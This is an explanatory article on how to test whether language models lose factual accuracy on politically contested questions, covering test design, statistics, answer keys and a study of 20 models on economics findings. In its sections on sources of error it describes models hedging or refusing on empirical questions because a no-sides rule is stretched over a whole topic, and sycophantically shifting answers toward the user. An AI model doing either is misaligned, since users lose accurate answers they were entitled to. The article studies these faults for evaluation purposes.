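# Measuring whether language models lose factual accuracy on politically charged questions

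## What the question is and why it is easily confused with political bias

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* cites a survey in which about one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics. Evidence can settle some of the questions people ask. Researchers want to know whether models get these questions wrong more often, or express confidence that is less justified, when the topic is politically divisive than when it is uncontroversial.

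Whether language models lose factual accuracy on politically charged questions is a narrower question than whether they lean left or right, the one that makes headlines. People often confuse the two, partly because many political questions involve both factual accuracy and political leaning.

### One topic, two questions

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. What happened to employment in those restaurants is an empirical question, meaning that evidence can settle it, at least in principle. Whether the state should have raised the wage is a normative question, about what is good or ought to be done, and evidence alone cannot settle it. The minimum wage is also a contested topic, meaning that public opinion on it divides along political lines, whatever the state of the evidence.

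Evidence may be able to settle a question without having settled it yet, as with the effect of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage on employment. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) estimated that after two years employment was about 3.5 per cent lower than it would have been without the law. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) used the same two government data sources and found an effect close to zero. In Dube's conventional comparison with other places, employment fell by 0.19 per cent for each 1 per cent that the law added to wages. When Dube reweighted those places so that their earlier trend matched California's, the fall shrank to 0.04 per cent. Dube estimated that the law raised pay by about 7 per cent, so these figures imply a loss of roughly 1.3 per cent or 0.3 per cent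 of jobs. The result depends heavily on which places represent California without the law. A third study, from Berkeley, used job postings, payroll records and mobile phone locations, and found that pay rose 11 per cent with no fall in employment, as Fortune (2026) reported.

A fair answer key would therefore have to accept any answer from about no change to a loss of a few per cent. It could still mark "a third of the jobs disappeared" as wrong.

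People can accept the same estimate of job losses and still disagree on the normative question of whether a minimum wage increase is good policy. In Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok took an earlier version of the Clemens estimates, put the loss at about 18,000 jobs, added the higher restaurant prices that everyone in the state pays, and did not see "a big win for workers". The Sling's reply, *Was California’s 2024 Minimum Wage Increase for Fast-Food Workers Bad Economic Policy?*, doubts the job losses but accepts them for the sake of argument, at 2.7 per cent. Out of every 1,000 workers, 973 then keep their jobs and earn about $7,200 more a year, or roughly $7 million in total. They could pay each of the 27 who lost work $100,000 and still come out well ahead, so the reply calls the increase a big win for workers. Tabarrok counts the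 costs to consumers, while the reply resists weighing workers against consumers because it sees no objective way to do so. More employment data would not resolve that disagreement.

Ordinary respondents behave in much the same way. In *How morality and efficiency shape public support for minimum wages*, Lennon, Teltser and colleagues (2023) asked 2,219 Americans to choose four times between a labour market with a minimum wage and one without, as the number of jobs lost to the minimum wage rose. About 42 per cent chose the minimum wage every time and 27 per cent never chose it, so the employment figures made no difference to the votes of more than two thirds of the sample.

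But few questions are purely about facts or purely about values. Answering "Was the California wage law a mistake?" requires both a factual claim and a value judgment. In 2013, the Kent Clark Center, which polls academic economists, tried to separate the two by asking about a $9 federal minimum wage in two statements. The first was that the increase would make it "noticeably harder" for low-skilled workers to find a job. The second was that the costs were small enough, compared with the benefits, to make it a desirable policy. Nearly half agreed with the second statement, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Austan Goolsbee commented that the answer to the second depends on "what your social welfare function looks like", meaning whose gains count and how much.

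Even the employment statement was not purely factual. David Cutler wrote that the word "noticeably" gave him pause. When the Kent Clark Center asked in 2015 whether a $15 minimum wage would leave employment "substantially lower", Richard Schmalensee replied that employment would probably be lower, but that it was "not clear at all" that it would be substantially lower. A test that asked a model this question and accepted only yes or no would partly measure how the model interprets "substantially".

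### Stance, accuracy and confidence

A study can measure the stance of a model's answer to a political question (which side it favours, or whose arguments it presents), its accuracy (whether its factual claims are true), or its confidence (how sure it sounds, or what probability the model attaches to a claim). Each can vary independently of the other two. Some invented answers to a question about the California law illustrate this.

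One model replies: "It was right to raise the wage. Estimates of the job losses run from about none to about 3.5 per cent, and better pay for everyone else is worth that." The reply takes a side, and its facts are fine. Another replies: "There are good arguments both ways. Supporters note that fast-food pay rose by half, while critics note that a third of the jobs disappeared. Reasonable people disagree." This sounds like a model of fairness, and both numbers are badly wrong. A third replies that the law cost exactly 3.5 per cent of jobs and that no serious economist doubts it. The number comes from a real study, but the certainty does not match a literature in which good researchers disagree. The opposite fault also exists. A model that answers "experts are divided" on whether childhood vaccines cause autism, which they do not, has weakened a claim that deserved full confidence. (The match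 between how confident a model is and how often it is right is its calibration, which needs tests of its own.)

US federal procurement policy treats truthfulness and neutrality as separate requirements, so a model could meet one and fail the other. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" covers partisan slant. The Office of Management and Budget's guidance to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles.

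Most of the well-known tests of political bias measure stance. The Washington Post ran one in 2026 that put policy questions to six chatbots and counted how often each gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reasonably describes it as a test of whether the responses were balanced. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 per cent. The figure was 50 per cent for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as a conservative chatbot, 43 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 per cent for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers.

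The Post's count does not measure how many factual errors GPT-5.5 made. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, for instance, but whether a state should execute people has no factually correct answer, and a reply that gives only the case for abolition may contain only true statements. Gemini's two-sided answers may contain many mistakes or none. The 80 per cent figure could describe a model that never gets a fact wrong or one that gets a fact wrong in every reply. The Post also told the models to answer in no more than thirty words, which leaves little room for a second side, so the figure is weak evidence even of how one-sided the models are in normal use.

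The Decoder points out that on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus. On those topics, a scoring scheme that rewards giving both sides can penalise a model for being correct. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) makes the more general point that models that stick to the facts can look partisan when the facts favour one party.

The AI companies' own tests are more elaborate, but they do not measure accuracy either. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. Another model grades the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, voicing personal opinions, covering only one side, and declining to answer without good reason. Factual error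 is not one of the five, and OpenAI notes that bias can appear "even when individual facts are correct".

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a different test, in which each model received 1,350 pairs of requests written from opposite political perspectives. A grader compared the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two replies. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 and Llama 4 Maverick 66. The score depends on how similar the two replies are in quality. Nobody checks their statistics against an answer key, so two essays based on equally plausible invented statistics could score as well as two sound ones.

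Free Systems gives a real example of an answer that was balanced but bad. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini who had harmed society more, Elon Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler. Gemini replied that both were bad and that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed the problem. The question is partly normative, so this is not a clean factual error, but Hitler killed millions of people, and no sensible weighing of harms makes it a close call. Free Systems concludes that developers need separate tests for factual accuracy and for distinguishing empirical claims from normative ones, and concedes that deciding when evidence counts as settled is "enormously difficult".

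### How a language model is made

To see why accuracy might suffer on contested topics in particular, it helps to know roughly where a model's answers come from.

Developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a vast body of text from websites, books, news and forums. The network takes a stretch of text and predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more likely. Enormous numbers of repetitions produce a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. The model picks up facts because predicting the word after "the capital of France is" requires one. But nothing in the procedure labels a sentence true or false, so the network is trained to predict a confident falsehood on a forum in the same way as a correct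 line in a textbook.

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further, in a stage called fine-tuning or post-training. They show it examples of good answers. They also have it write several replies to the same request, have people or another model pick the better ones, and adjust its parameters to make similar replies more likely. Often a separate reward model learns to score the replies. This training favours whatever the judges prefer, so it rewards accuracy if they check facts but can reward pleasant, fluent mistakes if they don't.

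Companies use this stage to shape political behaviour deliberately. Anthropic rewards Claude for replies that fit a list of written traits, one of which is to answer so that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". After training, the model receives standing instructions before each conversation, called the system prompt, which Anthropic reports can make a substantial difference on political topics. A chatbot may also have a filter that blocks some replies, or a search tool that supplies web pages for its answers. The same model can therefore behave differently through a programming interface than in the public chatbot, which matters when comparing studies.

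### Where accuracy could get lost

The most benign explanation for the errors is conflicting source text. A model trained on writing about the California law has been trained on the Clemens estimates, the Dube estimates and many opinion columns about both. Some of the text is also out of date. The figure of 2.7 per cent, for example, comes from the July 2025 version of a paper that Clemens and colleagues have since revised. Uncontested topics have this problem too, but to a lesser degree, because fewer people write to dispute the facts. If this were the only cause, errors should fall on both political sides, and contested questions should be no harder than obscure uncontested ones with equally messy sources.

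If a learned leaning damages accuracy, the model should instead make more mistakes when the truth is awkward for the side it favours than when it suits that side. This difference is called the directional gap. The leaning could come from the source text, from the judges' preferences in fine-tuning, or from deliberate choices by the company. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left despite its owner, Elon Musk, because it learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their outputs. It also suspects deliberate intervention on trans rights, where Grok's answer exactly matched Musk's public position. A leaning doesn't have to damage accuracy, since a model can favour one side's values and still report the evidence correctly.

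Models can also get facts wrong by deferring to the user. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe. Judges who prefer agreement can accidentally train models to do this. A related problem arises when a question takes an untrue claim for granted (a false premise), because a correct reply has to contradict the person asking. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of direct and loaded political questions, calls the reluctance to do so "face-saving bias" and warns that it may reinforce misconceptions. Errors caused by deference should change with the user or the wording even when the facts stay the same.

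It is hard to tell whether a model is deferring to the user or reflecting the text it was trained on. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tend to back the side whose language the prompt uses. This may be because Arabic text, for example, contains more of the Arab case, or because the model treats the language as a clue to what the user would like to hear. The result fits both explanations. It also concerns stance, so it does not establish that the models got any facts wrong.

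Rules that discourage answering are the remaining candidate. Anthropic has trained Claude to discuss perspectives on topics such as gun control and immigration without taking sides. That policy is defensible for normative questions, but "did this gun law reduce deaths?" is an empirical question about the same topic. A model that applies the rule to the whole topic will refuse or hedge (weaken a claim or set a counterclaim beside it) where the evidence supports a plain answer. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should be factually accurate on every topic and offer multiple perspectives only where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. The model still has to distinguish empirical questions from normative ones, and the economists needed two separate statements to do that for "was the wage law a mistake?"

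## How a fair test is built

Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of a set of chemistry questions right and 70 per cent of a set of immigration questions. The political content may have lowered its accuracy, or the chemistry questions may just have been easier. To find out which, a researcher has to change a question's political content without changing its difficulty. Psychologists faced the same problem when studying people, and one of their experiments is still the best-known attempt to solve it.

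### The skin cream and the gun ban

In 2013 Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. Some participants read that it had tested a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The correct way to judge the cream is to compare proportions, as McGill Office for Science and Society's *When Numbers Get Politicized* explains. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (75 per cent) got better, compared with 107 (84 per cent) of the 128 who did not use it, so the cream users did worse. People may wrongly conclude that the cream works because the number 223 stands out. They may compare it with the 75 cream users who did not get better, which ignores everyone who went without the cream, or with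 the 107 who got better without it, which ignores that far more people used the cream than didn't. The researchers chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer, and across the whole experiment 59 per cent of participants got it wrong.

Other participants saw the same four numbers, presented as results from a study of cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The columns counted cities where crime fell and cities where it rose. For both topics, the researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so the right answer was sometimes "better" and sometimes "worse". Each person saw only one version.

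Political outlook made no meaningful difference to answers about the skin cream, and people who were good with numbers did better. On the gun ban, liberal Democrats did better when the right answer was that crime fell, and conservative Republicans did better when it was that crime rose. Even in the top tenth for numerical skill, only 57 per cent of participants were right about the gun ban, compared with 75 per cent for the skin cream.

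The most famous result was that skill with numbers seemed to make the partisanship worse. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their side than when it suited the other side, compared with 25 points for less numerate people. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people do the sums carefully when a mental shortcut gives an unwelcome answer, and otherwise rely on the shortcut.

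That part has not held up well. An early replication failed, though Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), reasonably objected that it had tested only 66 students. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, addressed that objection by testing 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel on five political topics, using the original numbers. Participants were 9.3 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, but numerical skill improved accuracy just as much when the answer did not suit them. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 adults and found that skill amplified the effect of people's prior opinion about gun control but not the effect of their political identity.

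The simpler finding, that people read the same numbers less accurately when the topic is political, has replicated better. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) lists several follow-up studies that found the same effect.

One detail of the original experiment matters a lot for anyone who wants to copy it with language models. After allowing for political outlook and numerical skill, the researchers still found an advantage for one of the two gun-ban answers. A person of average outlook and skill was about 26 points likelier to be right when the correct answer was that crime rose than when it was that crime fell. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* describes a similar problem. Its 1,114 participants showed no significant partisan difference, but on some topics their accuracy depended strongly on which direction was correct. Some answers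 are simply more believable than others. Kahan could separate believability from partisanship because liberals and conservatives had read the same table. A single model offers no such comparison. If it reads the table better when the ban reduces crime, it may lean left, or it may have learned from real research to expect that result. A researcher therefore needs many topics, chosen so that the more believable answer suits the left about as often as the right. (Researchers have also put human experiments of this kind to models directly, as in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026).)

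### Three designs

Kahan kept the data the same and changed the topic. *Polistemics* (2026), a study of models that summarise political information, similarly gives a model the same evidence about parties twice, once with their real names and once with labels such as "Party A". Any consistent difference between the model's responses must therefore come from the names. This design holds the data, the reasoning and the right answer constant, but not the model's prior assumptions about the topic.

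The test also has practical weaknesses. Changing the topic can change more than the politics. Experimenters decided which patients got the cream, but cities decide for themselves whether to ban handguns, so a careful reader has more reason to doubt that the ban caused anything. The question asked only which cities were more likely to see crime rise or fall, but people may read it as a question about cause. The puzzle also has to be hard. When Gustafsson and colleagues made it easier by adding percentages to the table, the political bias shrank substantially. A current model can easily divide 223 by 298, and the table may well have been in its training data. If the model scores 100 per cent on both versions, the test is too easy to detect a difference. Even a well-made version tests how a model reads evidence it is given, while most users ask questions and rely on what the model has learned.

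Another approach keeps the fact and changes the words. "By how much did California's minimum wage for large fast-food chains rise in April 2024?" and "By how much did California's job-killing fast-food wage mandate rise in April 2024?" have the same answer, four dollars an hour. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses pairs like this, with "undocumented migrants" in one question and "illegal immigrants" in the other, although it measures the model's stance and not its accuracy. (Loaded questions, which build in a false premise, have a section of their own below.)

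Here the fact, its difficulty and the answer key stay constant. The wording can still affect the answer for non-political reasons, because the charged version may be longer or use rarer words. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality in 16 languages, found that a model's response to the same request changed with the phrasing, even within one language and one topic. So a good test includes a control, a third version that rewords the question just as heavily without adding politics. If accuracy drops as much on the control as on the charged version, the political content did not cause the drop.

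Rewording a question, however, does not reveal errors that a model makes under both wordings. A model that has learned a falsehood about immigration will probably repeat it whichever term the question uses. Both answers are then wrong, and the test shows no difference even though the model is badly misinformed about the topic.

A researcher has to compare different facts to find that kind of error, some contested and some not, matched for difficulty. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) do this with findings from economics journals in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, which the next section covers. This design comes closest to what users care about, but it is also the easiest to get wrong, because it holds constant only what the researcher thought to measure and match.

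### Measuring the gap

With any of these designs, the basic result is a subtraction:

**Contested-topic gap** = accuracy on neutral or uncontested questions − accuracy on charged or contested questions

**Directional gap** = accuracy where the truth suits side A − accuracy where the truth suits side B

A model can have either gap without the other. For example, a model might get 80 per cent of neutral questions right, 90 per cent of political questions whose answers suit the left and 70 per cent of those whose answers suit the right. If the political questions are split equally between the two sides, it also averages 80 per cent on them, so its contested-topic gap is zero while its directional gap is 20 points.

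The test should have equal numbers of questions whose correct answers suit each side, because an unequal split distorts the overall score. In the economics test, 57.7 per cent of the questions used for the directional gap had a correct answer that suited supporters of government intervention. A model that always gave the pro-intervention answer would score 57.7 per cent without knowing any economics, and one that always gave the pro-market answer would score 42.3 per cent. The directional gap would reveal the bias in both models, but the overall score would make the first look much better informed.

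Now take 400 questions, each in a neutral version and a charged version, with these invented results:

| | Charged version right | Charged version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral version right | 320 | 40 |
| Neutral version wrong | 16 | 24 |

The model gets 360 of the 400 neutral versions right (90 per cent) and 336 of the charged versions (84 per cent), so the contested-topic gap is 6 percentage points. The 320 pairs where it gets both versions right and the 24 where it gets both wrong cancel out in the subtraction. That leaves the 56 discordant pairs, where it gets only the neutral version right in 40 and only the charged version right in 16, which gives a gap of (40 − 16) / 400 = 0.06.

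If the charged wording made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, and about 28 of the 56 would favour the neutral version. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 16 would then come up by chance about twice in a thousand tries. Researchers often use an approximation called McNemar's test. In the version that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses, the statistic is (|40 − 16| − 1)² / 56, or about 9.4, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

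Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because a hard question tends to be hard in both versions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this gap is about 2.4 to 9.6 points. If the neutral and charged questions had been about unrelated facts, with the same scores, the interval would have been 1.4 to 10.6. An unpaired test would need about 660 questions of each kind, instead of 400, to match the paired test's precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same case for comparing two models question by question, and calls the extra precision "free".

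All of this assumes that the 400 pairs are independent. They are not if a researcher wrote 40 questions and worded each one ten ways, because a model that gets a fact wrong will tend to get it wrong in all ten wordings. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the margin of error on one popular reading test. Tripling it here would give an interval from about −5 to 17 points, which would no longer show that a gap exists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by treating each question and its paraphrases as one unit. It also runs a null test, comparing two samples of answers from the same unchanged model to check that the method doesn't report a difference when nothing has changed.

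### Questions the model does not answer

So far every answer has been right or wrong, but models also refuse. Suppose a model gets 100 neutral and 100 charged questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 84.2% |
| Charged | 68 | 12 | 20 | 68% | 85% |

One researcher counts refusals as failures and reports that a model's accuracy falls by 12 points on charged questions. Another excludes refusals and reports that the same model's accuracy rises slightly. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures how often the user gets a correct answer, and the second measures how far the user can trust an answer when the model gives one. On charged questions, the model is less useful but no less trustworthy, and it gives fewer false answers (12, compared with 15 on neutral questions). A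 single accuracy figure doesn't show this, so unanswered questions need to be reported in a separate column.

Even accuracy among answered questions can mislead, because the model's refusals determine which questions are counted. If it refuses mostly when it would have been wrong, this accuracy overstates what it knows. Had the model been forced to answer everything, it could have scored anywhere from 68 to 88 per cent on the charged questions and from 80 to 85 per cent on the neutral ones. Its score on the charged questions could therefore have been as much as 17 points lower than on the neutral ones, or as much as 8 points higher.

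### Where the right answers come from

The answer key is the weakest part of most of these tests. Good statistics cannot correct for a key that marks true answers as false, and on contested topics people dispute the key for the same reasons they dispute the topic.

Published research is the obvious source for questions about cause and effect, such as whether a policy raised employment, but journals do not publish a random sample of results. The economics test uses findings collected in *EconCausal* (2025), which draws on papers in top journals and calls the result a "selective subset". Language models helped to extract the findings, so some entries may be wrong or oversimplified. The answer key also records only the direction of an effect, so an answer that a minimum wage destroys a third of all jobs gets the same mark as an answer that it destroys 1 per cent.

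Critics can also object that academics lean left and that their findings do too. The 57.7 per cent figure is consistent with that, but equally consistent with government intervention working slightly more often than its opponents expect, or with chance in which questions economists study. A defender can reply that users who ask what the evidence shows want the research as it stands, and that nobody has a better source. I think that reply works as long as the researcher describes the result as agreement with published research rather than as truth.

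Official statistics suit questions about quantities. An agency can report how many people worked in California's fast-food restaurants in a given month, but not how many would have worked there without the new wage law, which is why Clemens and Dube could start from the same government data and reach different estimates. Agencies also revise their figures, and their definitions can be controversial. The official unemployment rate, for example, leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. A well-written question avoids most of these problems by naming the measure, the period and the date of release, but it then begins to sound unlike anything a real user would ask.

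Fact-checkers' verdicts cover claims that people really make. But fact-checkers choose claims that seem important or doubtful, so their archives are not a fair sample of what either party says. A verdict such as "half true" may mean that a number is wrong, or that it is right but lacks context. If the verdicts go against one party more often, partisans will disagree about whether the party or the fact-checkers are at fault, and the verdicts alone cannot settle it. Keeping only the claims on which several organisations agree gives a more defensible answer key, but it removes many of the difficult cases that the test was meant to include. A better option is to use the evidence that fact-checkers cite and ignore their ratings.

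Party statements are the right answer key for questions about what a party proposes. If a manifesto promises to abolish a tax, a model that denies this is wrong, whatever anyone thinks of the tax. Manifestos can be vague, and parties change their minds, so the key needs a date and should leave out anything ambiguous. Party statements don't establish whether a policy would work, so a test should not mark "this tax cut will pay for itself" as correct just because a party said so.

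The effect of errors in the answer key depends on the test's design. When a test compares questions about different facts, these errors can create a false gap. If the key is wrong about 6 per cent of the contested questions and none of the uncontested ones, a flawless model will appear to lose 6 points on contested topics. When both versions of a question rely on the same fact and the key has it wrong, a flawless model is marked wrong on both, so no gap appears. In this design, errors in the key tend to shrink a real gap. With yes-or-no questions and a key that is wrong one time in ten, a true gap of 6 points would be measured as 4.8 on average.

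There is a strong argument for paired questions, but pairing does not help with choosing the questions. A test made up mainly of myths popular on the right will make a left-leaning model look more accurate than it is, even if every answer in the key is correct. Easy precautions include fixing the key before seeing any model's answers, asking reviewers from both political sides to challenge it, and checking whether the result holds without the disputed questions.

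### Rare, recent and difficult facts

Even if the answer key is correct and the accuracy gap is real, politics may not be the cause, particularly when the contested and uncontested questions are about different facts.

Models learn facts more reliably when those facts appear often in the training text, so a fair test compares political questions with nonpolitical ones that are equally obscure. For example, "What did the 2019 evaluation of this state's gun law find?" could be paired with a question about the result of a 2019 trial of a skin treatment. "What is the capital of France?" would be a poor match because far more people have written down the answer. Researchers can estimate how obscure a fact is by counting how often the relevant names and terms appear in a large body of text.

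Recency causes a similar problem. Political questions often concern current events, and a model without a search tool has no information about events after its training text was collected. It may also give an answer that was correct when the text was written but no longer is. A model would make the same mistake about a football league table, so the political subject is not the cause. Testers can account for this by recording when each answer became true and comparing political and non-political questions of the same age.

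Difficulty is the hardest of these to handle, because somebody has to measure it. Lee and colleagues had a language model rate each economics question from 1 to 5, then compared questions of equal difficulty in the same field. The directional gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, so difficulty, as rated, explains little of it. But the model that rates difficulty may have the same weaknesses as the models under test. Using the tested models' own error rates would be worse, because matching questions on how often the models get them wrong removes the gap the test is meant to measure. Error rates among human experts would be a better measure, although they are expensive to collect and the experts' own politics could affect their answers.

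Matching questions on difficulty can also remove too much. People often argue about a policy because the evidence on it is mixed, so contested questions are harder on average. Matching fully on difficulty shows whether political content itself lowers accuracy. But someone who asks a chatbot about gun control gets wrong answers just as often whether the cause is politics or difficulty, so for that person the unmatched gap in accuracy is the relevant number.

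## Accuracy on contested and uncontested questions compared

Lee and colleagues tested 20 models on both contested and uncontested economics questions. All 20 were less accurate on the contested ones. Most were also less accurate when the evidence favoured free markets than when it favoured government intervention. Both results look solid as measurements, but whether politics caused either of them is much less clear.

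### Sorting the questions

The questions come from *EconCausal*, a collection of 10,490 findings about cause and effect from 2,595 papers in eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times, and the researchers kept the findings that appeared in at least two readings. Three other models then scored the findings for quality, and the researchers removed the 27 per cent that scored too low. Three economics professors, two of whom co-wrote the benchmark, checked 206 findings taken from the set before that final filter. They gave the recorded direction of the effect at least two marks out of three for about 98 per cent of these findings, so the answer key probably contains few outright errors.

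Each question gives the model a short paragraph of context, a cause and an outcome. For example, the context might describe a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession, and the model must say how the rise affected employment. It has four possible answers: the outcome went up, it went down, there was no statistically significant effect, or the effect was mixed, meaning that it differed between groups or between methods of analysis.

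A finding counts as contested if supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers. Lee and colleagues asked four language models (versions of GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok) what each camp would expect. They told the models that most findings are not contested, and that a disagreement counts only if it comes directly from the divide between government and market. One example of a contested finding was the effect of the minimum wage on employment, and an uncontested example was the effect of an oil price shock on inflation. Lee and colleagues took the models' majority answer as each camp's expectation, and the two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, about one in ten.

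The labelling models were given the paper's title but not the study's result. Economists often put the result in the title, though, and the paper may also have been in the models' training data. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the labels, and one accepted about 94 per cent and the other about 98 per cent. That is reassuring, but accepting an existing label is an easier test than independently writing the same one. The definition also covers only economic politics, so a question about abortion or policing counts only if it divides people over the role of government in the economy.

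### How far accuracy falls

The table gives the averages for 13 closed models, which companies run on their own computers, and 7 open ones, which anyone can download, along with a few individual models. The two gaps are in percentage points, and all the other figures except the last column are percentages of questions answered correctly. (Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the figures beside them because of rounding.)

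| | Uncontested | Contested | Contested-topic gap | Truth suits market | Truth suits intervention | Directional gap | Error-direction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models, average | 74.5 | 60.8 | 13.7 | 64.1 | 72.5 | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| Open models, average | 63.8 | 51.7 | 12.1 | 51.9 | 66.1 | +14.2 | +7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.2 | 55.7 | 18.5 | 55.8 | 68.6 | +12.8 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.6 | 57.5 | 14.1 | 55.3 | 75.5 | +20.3 | +16.9 |
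| GPT-5.2 | 75.8 | 62.9 | 12.9 | 64.2 | 74.4 | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.2 | 65.8 | 12.4 | 75.5 | 77.1 | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7 | 66.2 | 11.5 | 71.7 | 68.4 | −3.3 | −10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.5 | 76.3 | 7.2 | 83.0 | 82.6 | −0.4 | −7.3 |

The contested-topic gap is 13.7 points for closed models and 12.1 for open ones. Among individual models, it ranges from 7.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 18.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Since all 20 models show the gap and there are more than a thousand contested questions, it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

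The study matched contested questions whose answers favor intervention with contested questions whose answers favor the market, but it did not match contested questions with uncontested ones. The gaps of 13.7 and 12.1 points are therefore raw differences between two sets of questions on different topics, and may partly reflect differences in difficulty.

The contested questions are likely to be harder than the uncontested ones, whatever their politics. A question with an obvious answer can hardly be contested, because both camps will expect that answer. Both expect an oil price shock to raise inflation, for example, so that finding goes in the uncontested set. The contested set is left largely with questions on which economic theory predicts effects in both directions. A fair comparison would set these beside questions that are equally ambiguous but not politically charged, such as whether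 lower interest rates make households save more or less. Lower rates make saving less rewarding, but they also mean that people have to save more to reach the same target.

Accuracy also depends on the type of answer. Of the 1,056 contested questions, 878 have a correct answer that one of the two camps expected. Neither camp expected the correct answer to the other 178, and the published averages imply that closed models got only about 21 per cent of these right and open models about 10 per cent. The correct answer to many of the 178 is probably no effect or a mixed effect, since models rarely answer that there was no effect and usually get both kinds of question wrong. Across 19 models on the economics questions in *EconCausal*, average accuracy was 80 per cent when the outcome went up, 66 per cent when it went down, 18 per cent when there was no significant effect and 14 per cent when the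 effect was mixed.

Without those 178 questions, accuracy on contested topics rises to about 69 per cent for closed models and 60 per cent for open ones, and the gap shrinks to 5.5 and 3.7 points. These figures understate the gap, because uncontested questions sometimes have null or mixed answers too, which this comparison still includes. If one uncontested question in ten had such an answer, and closed models got a fifth of those right, their accuracy on the other nine would be about 81 per cent and the gap would rise to 12 points. The true like-for-like gap depends on the mix of answers in each group, which the headline comparison does not hold constant.

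Political leaning does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy on contested questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash have no detectable lean towards intervention, yet they lose 11.5 and 7.2 points on these questions. Something else must account for at least part of the drop in those two models, and ambiguity is the obvious candidate.

### Which way the errors lean

The directional gap uses only the 878 questions where the published result matches what one side would expect. That side is supporters of intervention in 507 questions (57.7 per cent) and supporters of the market in 371. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on the first group. The average gap was 8.5 points for closed models and 14.2 for open ones.

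The gap persisted in several checks. Across five rewordings of the instructions, each run three times on 16 of the models, it stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 13.1 and 14.6 for open ones. Matching the two sides on difficulty barely narrowed it, but the match was somewhat rough, because the difficulty ratings came from GPT-5 mini, which was given the correct answers and is also one of the 20 models tested. Models are also more accurate on increases than on decreases, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. In a regression that controls for the model, the field, the difficulty rating and the direction of the effect, the odds of a correct answer are still about 1.5 times as high when the truth favors intervention.

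The three exceptions are Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.9), Claude Opus 4.6 (−3.3) and Gemini 3 Flash (−0.4). With this many questions, the margin of error on a single model's gap is about 6 points either way, so these three have no measurable lean toward either markets or intervention. The company that made them doesn't explain this, since Claude Haiku 4.5 has one of the larger gaps among the closed models. Age may matter more. Lee and colleagues found that earlier models cluster on the intervention side and that the most recent releases have drifted away from it. Grok's gap fell from 9.2 points in Grok 3 to 1.6 in Grok 4.1 Fast. All of these models now have successors, which may have continued or reversed the trend.

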